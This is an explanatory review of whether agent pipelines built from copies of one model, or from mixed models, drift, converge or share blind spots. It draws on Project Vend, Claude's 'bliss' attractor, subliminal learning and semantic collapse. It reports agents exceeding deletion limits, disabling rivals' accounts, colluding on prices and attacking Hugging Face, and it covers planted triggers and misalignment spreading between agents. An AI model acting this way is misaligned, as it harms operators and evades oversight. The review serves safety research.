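# Single-model and mixed-model agent pipelines and self-reinforcing drift

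## Agent pipelines, model copies and self-reinforcing drift

An agent pipeline is software in which the output of one call to a language model becomes the input of another. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It works as an agent when the surrounding software gives it a goal, lets it act over several steps and connects it to tools such as a file editor or a web browser. In most pipelines, a planner sets the task, a worker carries it out, and a checker accepts or rejects the result. Often one model fills every role, so the agents are copies of each other with different instructions. Are copies especially prone to push each other away from the task? Does using a different model in one of the roles prevent that, or does it cause new problems? Both questions came up in practice in Project Vend, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents ran a small shop.

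For example, a user might write, "Logging in fails when the password contains a space. Fix it, and delete nothing outside the auth folder." The planner writes a brief telling the worker to reproduce the fault, change the function that reads the password and add a test. The worker edits the files and writes a summary. The checker receives the brief, the summary and perhaps the edited files, and either accepts the work or sends the worker a list of complaints. The three agents exchange only text and files, so if the planner's brief omits the sentence about deletion, the worker never receives that limit. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) lists this kind of failure, in which "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" somewhere between storage and retrieval. In another failure it lists, permission to inspect becomes permission to edit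 a live system's configuration.

Real systems have the same structure. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a pipeline for writing whole applications. Its first version was a same-model pipeline that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The planner expanded a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification with 16 features, and the agents communicated through files they wrote for each other. The engineer kept technical detail out of the planner's job for fear that a mistake there would affect all the later work. Microsoft sells a mixed-model pipeline in its Researcher tool, where OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it before delivery. GPT and Claude come from different model families, meaning different developers and lines of training. A pipeline can also mix models within a family, such as two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and then the difference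 between the roles is presumably smaller.

### What two copies share

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Two instances of the same model share all their weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. They therefore share the effects of training, including knowledge, gaps in knowledge, favourite phrasings and any inclination to praise or agree. Each instance has its own context, which is the text the model processes at a given moment: the role prompt ("you are the checker"), the messages so far and the results of tools. Their tools may differ too. Software usually draws each next word at random from the model's predictions, which adds a little more variety because the same context can produce two different replies.

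Agents that share a model can be more alike than people expect. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, scaffolding (the surrounding software) and underlying model. When a group of agents on one model came online together to build a game, 18 of 30 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no assigned subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

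A role prompt changes what a copy attends to, and pipeline builders rely on that. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied panels in which four instances of one model review the same code, one each for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. The instances differ only in persona and objective. Using a different model for a role also changes the weights, but the new model may still have the same habits. Ganesh and colleagues found many security blind spots that recurred across model families.

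### Correlated errors, convergence and drift

Discussions of agents that resemble each other tend to run together three things that need different evidence and probably different remedies.

Two models have correlated errors when they get the same items wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. If each model is wrong on 10% of items, independent errors would overlap on about 1% of items, so an overlap of 6% means the errors are correlated. This can happen even if the models never exchange any output. In a pipeline, correlated errors make a checker less useful. Suppose a worker answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A checker that accepts all the right answers and half of the wrong ones leaves 90 accepted answers, 89% of them correct. The verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct, is about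 nine points. If the checker instead shares the worker's blind spots and accepts 18 of the 20 wrong answers, the gain falls below two points. This loss is not drift, because the checker read each answer only once.

Convergence does require an exchange, because agents become more alike by reading each other's output. An extreme form is echoing, in which an agent drops its assigned role and mirrors its partner. For panels that give scores over several rounds, Ganesh and colleagues split the process into separate measures. Conformity is a fall in the variance of the agents' scores from one round to the next. Polarization is a move of the average score toward either end of the scale, and inertia is a shrinking change in the average each round. For example, if four reviewers using a scale from 1 to 5 go from scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 to 3, 3, 3, 3, they have conformed without changing the average.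 If all four then move to 4, the panel has polarized, but the variance stays the same.

Ganesh and colleagues found that over five rounds of code review, hiring decisions and scientific peer review, the variance fell by at least half in most settings. The average moved much less, by up to half a point in some cases, and the changes in the last round were about a fifth the size of those in the first, or smaller. These panels converged strongly but shifted only modestly and at a slowing rate, unlike runaway drift.

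Convergence can also be beneficial. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran about 10,000 communities of agents, mostly of 32 members, that exchanged messages for eight rounds and revised their votes. Opinions typically started weak and grew stronger as the agents exchanged messages. This helped on mathematics problems, where majorities switched from wrong to right answers more often than from right to wrong. On political statements, which have no answer key, the same process often moved groups to the right of the political spectrum. In some groups the initial majority weakened or lost, so the process did not simply reinforce whatever most agents believed at the start.

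Self-reinforcing drift is movement away from the task or the starting behavior in which each agent's output strengthens the same tendency in the next. The lost instruction about the auth folder is movement away from the task, but it isn't self-reinforcing drift, because a single careless handover explains it and nothing has been reinforced. It would become self-reinforcing if the worker's summary mentioned some tidying-up, the planner's next brief then asked for a broader tidy, and the worker deleted more and reported it more enthusiastically.

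An attractor is a pattern of behavior that long exchanges settle into from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in self-play, an exchange between two instances of one model, and in mixed-play, an exchange between two different models. Amplification is only one of the ways an exchange can reach an attractor. When Ko and Geiping let copies of the same model discuss controversial topics without assigning them a side, each model settled at its own characteristic level of support and did not grow steadily more extreme.

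Exchanges of this kind are often closed loops, in which the agents receive only each other's output. A pipeline doing real work usually has some outside check, meaning information that no language model in the pipeline produced, such as a test result, a database record or a human decision. In the login example, the result of running the new test is an outside check, but the checker's opinion of the worker's summary is not, even if the checker runs on a different model.

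A model can also be trained on its own output, which changes its weights. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained models on text they had generated and found that traits mostly persisted or faded. Traits grew reliably stronger under one method, continual training on preferences between answers, but this effect disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. These results are reassuring about training but have little bearing on pipelines, where the weights stay fixed and any drift has to travel through the messages.

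### A simple feedback model

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay about conversations between copies of Claude, gives the usual explanation of how drift could travel that way. A bias too slight to notice in a single reply can keep growing when the model repeatedly builds on its own output. The arithmetic below illustrates this with numbers that nobody has fitted to data.

Let x be the strength of some trait in a message, such as the amount of praise beyond what the task calls for. An agent that reads a message of strength x replies with one of strength gx, where g is the agent's gain. The agent amplifies the trait if g is above 1 and weakens it if g is below 1. Two agents take turns replying, and a round is one reply from each.

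| Gain of agent A | Gain of agent B | Factor per round | Factor after ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | about 6.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.84 | about 0.42 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | about 1.47 |

Whether the trait grows or shrinks depends only on the product of the two models' gains. A gain of 1.2 is hard to see in one reply, but if two copies both have it, the trait grows about sixfold in ten replies. If one copy is replaced by a model with a gain of 0.7, the trait shrinks. With a gain of 0.9, the replacement damps the trait each time it replies, but the trait still grows overall because the product is 1.08. The replacement's gain has to be below about 0.83 for the trait to shrink.

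The table also shows that, in this model, whether mixing different models damps a trait depends on their gains. Two copies with a gain of 0.9 would shrink the trait to about a third of its original size in ten replies. Replacing one copy with a different model whose gain is 1.2 moves the exchange to the bottom row, where the trait grows.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) defines an agent loop as the repeated application of one operation to a text. The definition covers loops whose steps use different models, but the experiments used only single-step loops. When a model repeatedly paraphrased a text, its outputs settled into a stable region of meaning, but when the same model was repeatedly asked to negate, they did not. So a gain, if there is such a thing, depends on the prompt as well as the model. Tacheny also warns that the classical theorems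 about stability assume conditions that no one can verify for operations on text. In addition, a message can hold only so much praise, so exponential growth must eventually level off, and the table can at best describe the early part of an exchange.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) did fit a recurrence to data in *Drift No More?*. At each turn of a conversation, they measured D, the distance between a model's predictions for its next words and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD. In the terms used above, the gain is 1 + b, so steadily growing drift would need a positive b, but every b they reported was negative. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the fitted D stops changing at −a/b, or about 20.4. Drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal usually lowered it.

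This is evidence against the assumption that drift must compound, but the roughly flat curves are better support than the fitted slopes. Pure noise around a constant level produces a slope b of about −1, and two of the three models without reminders had values within 0.05 of that. These were also task conversations, with a goal in the prompt and new input from scripted instructions or a tool-using agent, so what happens in a closed loop is still unknown.

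One trait can provoke another, which matters for mixed pairs and which a single-trait example leaves out. Suppose a message carries both praise and urgency. Model A halves both but also adds praise in response to urgency, so it maps (praise, urgency) to (0.5 praise + 1.2 urgency, 0.5 urgency). Model B also halves both but adds urgency in response to praise, so it maps the same pair to (0.5 praise, 1.2 praise + 0.5 urgency).

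When A talks to a copy of itself, starting with one unit of each trait, praise first rises to 1.7, then falls to 1.45, then 1.03, and is down to about 0.02 by the tenth reply. It falls because the urgency that feeds it halves with every reply and nothing replaces it. Someone who stopped watching after one reply would report amplification. When B talks to its own copy, the traits' roles are reversed, so urgency rises briefly and then dies out.

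When the two models alternate, A's first reply carries 1.7 units of praise and 0.5 of urgency. B replies with 0.85 units of praise and 2.29 of urgency, A with 3.17 and 1.15, and B with 1.59 and 4.38. Each model now supplies what the other responds to, which creates a loop that neither has alone. Praise and urgency soon grow about 1.9-fold per round, faster than with the two amplifying copies in the table, and after ten replies urgency is at about 30.

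Mathematicians have long known that this can happen. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) gives a more extreme example with two operations. Applying either one twice in a row reduces everything to zero, but alternating them multiplies one component by four each round. A pipeline engineer could therefore test each model against its own copy, see both exchanges settle, and learn nothing about how the two models behave together. Real models may not have cross-responses that match so neatly, since the example's numbers were chosen to make them match. Treating the responses as fixed is also a simplification. Ko and Geiping found that partners pull each other unequally, and that the size of the pull depends on the pair.

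Researchers and engineers hold three views about copies and mixtures of models, and each corresponds to a different outcome of this arithmetic. The first is that copies of one model reinforce each other's habits. On this view, the typical pairing is 1.2 with 1.2, and a different model, closer to 0.7, damps the drift. The second is that the closed loop itself causes the drift. On this view, changing one of the models makes little difference, because most current models amplify much the same tendencies. Ganesh and colleagues found the same broad convergence in panels of mixed models as in panels of copies, which fits the second view as far as convergence goes. The third is that mixing models causes failures of its own, in which case the praise-and-urgency loop is the main concern.

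A single transcript rarely shows why a conversation between two models drifts. The online essay *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* includes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in which the language about consciousness and cosmic comedy grows steadily more ornate. Pairing two different models plainly did not damp the escalation. Both models may amplify that kind of talk on their own, or each may supply what sets the other off. Telling these explanations apart takes two more conversations from the same opening, one between two copies of Claude and one between two copies of Kimi.

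## The case that copies of one model reinforce each other's habits

A language model tends to continue in the manner of the text it has just read. Text from a copy of the same model already shares its habits, so nothing in that text pulls the next reply in another direction. This is the reason to expect two copies to behave like the amplifying pair in the feedback model, with each reply slightly strengthening a shared habit.

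Shared blind spots can make this worse, because the planner may base its next brief on an error that the checker missed. The strongest case against same-model pipelines is that copies both add to each other's leanings and lack the knowledge that would make one of them object.

Few people defend every part of this case. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has argued that small leanings accumulate, and Anthropic has blamed a shared model for blind spots in one of its own pipelines. William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws the most practical conclusion in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). Anderson recommends that a monitor, a model that watches other agents for misconduct, should always be a different model from the agents it watches, and ideally one from a different family. Anderson says that most monitors are already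 different models, but that they less often come from a different family.

Anderson's reasoning concerns misbehavior that depends on context. An agent may behave well in nearly every situation, then start to pursue a forbidden goal after reading some particular text. After a group of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, Anderson concluded that when one instance goes wrong in this way, others are likely to follow. They may influence each other, or they may all read the same thing, such as a planted trigger in a code repository that every agent uses. Because copies respond similarly to the same text, a shared file can affect them all even if they never communicate. The recommendation therefore rests largely on correlated errors. It would be good advice for monitors even if copies never reinforced each other's habits, and it leaves open whether a developer should also use different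 models for the planner and the worker.

### Conversations between copies of Claude

The best-known evidence for amplification comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the company's pre-release tests. Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 with almost no instructions beyond lines such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence, then moved on to thanking each other lavishly. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages of blank space. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this, and called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

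Anthropic counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each, though it didn't report exactly what share of conversations reached bliss. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one, about 54 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji.

Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten explains these conversations by comparing them to a picture that ChatGPT reproduces hundreds of times. Each reproduction is slightly inexact, and Alexander supposes that the errors lean very slightly toward adding ethnic diversity. After enough rounds, the people in the picture have become grotesque racial caricatures. Alexander attributes Claude's bias to its character. Anthropic presumably trained it to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and it ended up with a persona he describes as "kind of a hippie". On his account, when two copies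 talk with nothing else to steer the conversation, that bias builds up as the errors in the picture do.

Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, two Anthropic researchers who ran such experiments, discussed this explanation in the interview *Claude Finds God*. Bowman thought it was "about right". Fish was surprised that a single theme dominated, since Claude has many leanings, and could only suggest that this one is subtly stronger than the rest. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, raised what seems a more serious objection. If each copy exaggerates what the other wrote, the conversation should become ever more frantic, but very long conversations calm down into near-silence. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases, from ordinary discussion of consciousness to speculation, then mania, then calm. A single trait amplified by the same amount at each turn can't produce that sequence. Several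 traits that amplify each other might, though that is a guess about these transcripts.

Bowman also described a mundane route into bliss. The copies discuss a topic until they reach a natural stopping point, then start thanking each other, and the thanks escalate. Another result from the system card fits this description. When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns, typically with philosophy and gratitude but without the bliss. The state seems to occur only if the loop continues after the agents have run out of things to do, so a pipeline that stops when the job is finished may never reach it, whichever models it uses.

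Claude Opus 4 also reached the bliss state outside free conversations. In automated audits, where Anthropic gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In the published example, an auditor tries to draw out dangerous behavior, and the model moves from planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing to writing lines about a gateless gate. A task does not always prevent this drift, which should concern anyone who runs long pipelines. But the same figure weakens the case that copies are the cause. The auditor had its own purpose and was not chatting freely, so the model could reach bliss without a copy that had no particular goal and agreed with everything.

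Later Claude models' conversations with their own copies end differently. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, then sorted them by main topic and by how they ended.

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Celebratory affirmations and cosmic symbols (32%) |
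| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about how to end the conversation (55%) |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. The 32% for Opus 4.1 is based on how conversations ended, while the "most" for Opus 4 is based on the themes they had reached, so the two are not directly comparable. Average emoji use also fell, from 1,306 per conversation with Opus 4.1 to 37 with Mythos Preview. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the two instances wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye. One promised not to answer any more symbols, but they kept exchanging emoji and farewells.

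The endings differ so much from model to model that where copies end up evidently depends on the weights they share, which supports the reinforcement view. But Anthropic also found a lack of direction across all the models. Some conversations began with a small task the instances had invented, but this structure faded within a few turns. Because this failure was common to every model, it points more to the empty loop than to any particular leaning. Anthropic paired each model only with itself, so these conversations can't show whether a partner from another family would have prevented the bliss or joined in.

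### Project Vend's shopkeeper and chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which copies of one model helped run a real shop. Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, sold snacks, drinks and novelty goods to Anthropic's staff. In the first phase it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic moved it to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools and a manager, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Cash set targets, such as 100 sales in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents. Anthropic hoped this pressure would stop Claudius from giving indiscriminate discounts and free items.

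Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Cash also denied more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. On the reinforcement view, this shift from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits is what one would expect when a manager has the same generous habits as the employee.

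The two agents also talked at night. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting for hours and that the conversation had spiralled into "eternal transcendence". In one exchange Cash announced, mostly in capital letters, an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius called it "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and replied with a list of completion metrics, which included $527, an infinite sales pipeline across four continents and 27 notes recording the journey. Anthropic pointed out the resemblance to the bliss state. Because these agents had a business to run, they drifted in business language, describing targets and milestones as cosmic accomplishments. The messages fit the definition of self-reinforcing drift well, since each agent answers celebration with more celebration.

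A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Cash saw a problem. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and drafted terms for 400 pounds, then cancelled the plan when another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Anthropic concluded overall that Cash "shared many of the deficiencies and blind spots of Claudius", which it said made sense because the two had the same underlying model.

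That remark is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic did not test it, and reported no version of the shop with a chief executive from another model family. Any model might well have missed an obscure law about onions if it had not been told to look for one. Anthropic also suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Other developers also train their models to be helpful, so a chief executive from another family could easily have had the same weakness. It is also hard to judge how lenient the 89% approval rate was without knowing how many of the requests deserved approval.

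The improvements also came while the agents were still copies of one model. An agent with a different role prompt and the power to refuse apparently restrained a habit it shared with the agent below it, at least for discounts. Anthropic eventually curbed the nightly spiritual talk with more aggressive prompting. It counted procedures among its most effective changes, such as requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Clothius, an agent added to make custom merchandise, was a more successful colleague than Cash, which Anthropic attributed partly to the clear separation between Clothius's role and Claudius's.

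Project Vend was not a controlled trial, so the rival interpretation needs the same caution. Models, tools and instructions all changed during the second phase, and Anthropic's employees were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the 80% fall in discounts may have had little to do with Cash. Project Vend does show that two copies of a model with assigned jobs can drift together for a whole night, and that prompting can largely stop it.

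### When every copy makes the same choice

Copies can also cause trouble without influencing each other. In the August 2026 experiments where Anthropic saw 18 of 30 agents pick the same branch name, it also told a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half chose to build either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents on similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

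Identical behavior does more damage when agents compete for a scarce resource than when they choose the same branch name. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Frequent requests may be sensible for one agent if the others send fewer, but they are useless when every agent does the same.

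Reasoning alike can also help agents collude. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, Anthropic told each agent to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channels, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. A developer who relies on competition between copies to keep them honest may therefore get very little competition.

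Yet copies of one model do not always agree. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to convert the same program to another programming language, but gave each a different target language and did not tell them about each other. The instances quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. This weakens the claim that a copy has no reason to object to another copy's work, because a small difference in instructions can give it one.

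The hidden-profile test, which measures whether a group can pool what its members know, is probably the most informative of these experiments for a pipeline designer. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four have favor the worse option, but each agent also has facts that the others lack, and these reveal the better one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups on the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' mistakes came from how they shared and weighed the evidence.

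Each of those groups consisted of copies of a single model, including the groups that did well. Using a stronger model removed most of the failure without mixing models. As Anthropic notes, discussions between people also tend to converge on what everyone already knows, and people don't share weights. Identical weights are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this failure, although they could make it worse.

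All the agents in the August experiments were Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude. The experiments show how alike copies behave, but they had no mixed group for comparison, so models from other developers may favor ray tracers just as much.

### Signals that pass between copies

Some of the strongest evidence that copies are a special case comes from research on training. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can transmit a trait through unrelated data. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that did not match a strict number format, then trained a "student" from the same base model on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, although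 the data never mentioned owls. The same method transmitted misalignment, a tendency toward harmful answers, through reasoning that the researchers had filtered to look harmless.

The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, influenced a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues found transmission between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, though, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of an earlier training run.

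They also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. In a simplified version, let w be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and let the teacher's weights become w + d, where d is a small change that carries the trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is d·JᵀJd, which equals |Jd|².

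Because a square is never negative, the step can't move the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This is true even if the input is a list of numbers and the trait is a love of owls. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds. The full theorem of Cloud and colleagues also requires a shared starting point and covers a single, sufficiently small step.

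Later work has found transmission between models that are not copies, even though it is no longer guaranteed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied Pythia, a set of small research models. Traits passed between models that started from different random weights and were trained on their data in a different order. Traits also passed in both directions between a model with 160 million parameters and one with 410 million. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word, transmission was not consistently stronger between copies of the same model.

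Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found transmission across base models, but it was weak, and they still regard the effect as strongest when teacher and student share a base. Even with a shared base, the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training could alter it only through a very small add-on called a rank-1 adapter.

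*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation for the weaker transfer between models. It used steering directions, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to induce a trait. Across ten traits, adding a trait's direction helped a model predict text generated under that trait, and it did so more reliably when the same model had generated the text than when another model had. Part of the signal thus seems to be specific to each model, which fits the idea that a model can pick up things in a copy's output that a different model would miss.

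But subliminal learning requires training, so it can't occur inside an ordinary pipeline. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, looked for a similar effect that works through messages alone. They first prompted a model to love each three-digit number in turn and recorded which numbers also made it favor a particular animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, 613 was associated with lions. They then built a chain of six copies of the model, each passing a message to the next, and told the first to love a chosen number and spread that love. They discarded the conversations, fewer than 1%, in which a message named the animal.

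The bias weakened as it spread from agent to agent. With the numbers chosen for lions, the first agent named the animal on average 427 times as often as an agent without the conversation, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, so they are a fairer baseline. Compared with them, the effect fell from about 20-fold in the first agent to about twofold in the sixth. Of the ten animals Weckbecker and colleagues tested, only three still showed a significant difference between chosen and random numbers in the sixth agent.

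In a second test, Weckbecker and colleagues used a chain of three agents and a quiz about common misconceptions. They compared numbers that had raised the model's accuracy with numbers that had lowered it. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third.

This is evidence that a bias can spread between copies, but not that copies reinforce it. A reinforced bias should grow along the chain, and this one mostly shrank. Weckbecker and colleagues also sent the messages back from the last agent to the first, which could have let the bias build up between neighbors, but the results were similar. They had planted the bias deliberately and ordered the first agent to spread it, so natural drift through this channel is presumably even weaker.

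Whether the bias crosses model families is unknown. Weckbecker and colleagues found that it spread in chains of Qwen agents and in separate chains of agents running Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but they did not mix the two families in one chain. They expect each model to have its own links between numbers and animals, so a Llama agent in a chain of Qwen agents might repeat 613 without leaning toward lions. The next Qwen agent could still acquire the bias from the repeated number, so placing a single model from another family in the middle of a pipeline might do little to stop the spread.

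Openly stated ideas do not need such private associations to spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with a cause to promote into a team of six coding agents. They counted the cause as having spread to another agent if that agent's memory file clearly advocated it at the end. Benign causes such as whale welfare generally spread across the models they tested. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among agents on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

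For harmful messages, then, the choice of model matters, and adding a different model to a team of copies would probably help only if it is more resistant than they are. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's system prompt, which is simpler than changing models, made the agent almost completely immune.

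## The case that the closed loop causes drift whichever models are in it

When Anthropic let its models talk to copies of themselves, the conversations ended in different ways, but every model's conversations lost direction. The closed-loop view holds that this happens because whatever already dominates the conversation shapes the next reply, which then becomes part of the conversation and narrows its range of meaning. On this view, a model from another family would continue the same history in much the same way.

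Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, come closest to defending this view. They use "semantic collapse" to mean that agents keep using new words while the range of meanings they express narrows. They compare this to the effect of repeatedly training models on model-written text, except that here the weights never change. They don't claim that collapse is inevitable, and they treat the theorems they cite about closed systems as analogies.

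### How the history takes over

Suppose the planner's brief on the login fault from the first example covers three possible causes, with 60% of the discussion on the function that reads the password, 30% on the web form and 10% on the database. The worker bases its reply on the brief, but gives the leading cause a somewhat larger share. The checker does the same with the worker's reply, and the planner bases its next brief on what the checker wrote.

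In an invented example, each message weights every cause by its previous share raised to the power 1.5, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The 60/30/10 split becomes about 70/25/5 after one message, 81/17/1 after two, and 91/9/0.2 after three. The agents have almost stopped mentioning the database, though nobody has ruled it out.

The exponent has the same role as the gain in the earlier feedback model, so a second model that took every other turn would widen the discussion again only if the second model's exponent were below about 0.67. The closed-loop view rests on the assumption that few current models have an exponent that low.

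Rare ideas can also vanish by chance. Suppose the agents have no bias toward any cause, and each of the next ten messages takes up one cause at random according to its share. If the database's share is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten messages mentions it. Once the older messages drop out of the context, the idea can return only if a model produces it from its weights. A different model might help here, because it may have learned about a database fault that the others would never suggest.

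Kong and colleagues looked for this process inside a model. They replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and examined its induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and promote whatever came after it. In 759 cases where the earlier text contained competing continuations, the model's top prediction matched the dominant one 61% of the time. The heads that copied most strongly also favored dominant continuations modestly more as the conversation went on.

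The researchers also compressed the transcripts with gzip, a program that shrinks files by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier ones. Later text added less to the compressed size when gzip had already processed the preceding conversation. A run's own history helped more than the history of another run on the same model, and the gap grew, so the agents were not just adopting a generic style.

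Their word counts are harder to interpret. Of the most common words in the early part of a run, 92% still appeared in the final stretch, compared with 17% of the rarest. But much of that gap could exist without any narrowing, because a rare word with a constant one-in-ten chance of appearing in any stretch will be missing from the last one nine times in ten.

### Three agents with nothing to do

The transcripts came from a nearly pure closed loop. In the standard version, three agents on the same model talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds, taking turns in random order. Their prompt says they exist in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and can take any action they want. They have no task, role or reward. A referee model routes the messages but adds nothing. Kong and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with three runs per condition.

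The researchers used a separate model to turn each ten-round stretch of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. Within-run diversity is the distance between the current stretch and the first stretch of the same run. Cross-run diversity is the distance between separate runs at the same point, so it is low if all the runs end up on similar subjects. As a check, two other models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of stretches without access to the distances, and their ratings agreed closely with the distances.

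In the 1,000-round runs, within-run diversity rose early and then levelled off. Over the second half it changed by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A curve fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted the level about 900 rounds later with an average error of 0.06. The agents kept introducing new words throughout.

The name "within-run diversity" is misleading in a discussion of drift, because the metric measures distance from the start. Three agents that moved further and further into mysticism over 1,000 rounds would score high, and they would score near zero if they had stuck to their brief. A flat curve means that the agents stopped moving away from where they began, which is nearly the opposite of runaway drift.

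Measures that ignore the starting point give better evidence that the agents narrowed, though the amount ranges from slight to considerable depending on the measure. The normalized Vendi score, which rates how varied a sample of passages is, fell about 3%, from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. The change was larger in an analysis of which words occur together, where the effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

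Discussions among people range more widely than discussions among models. Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and had groups of three agents discuss each one at the same length as the human thread. The average distance from the start was 0.507 for the people and 0.367 for the models. The human threads became slightly more varied as they went on, while the models' discussions became slightly less varied. More people than agents took part, but adjusting for that only reduced the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, the 92nd message was on average 0.748 from the first among people and 0.458 among models.

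A Reddit thread isn't a closed loop, though. Commenters bring their own experience, and many presumably answer the question without reading the other answers. The comparison shows that these models cover a narrower range than people do, but not how much of the difference comes from the loop.

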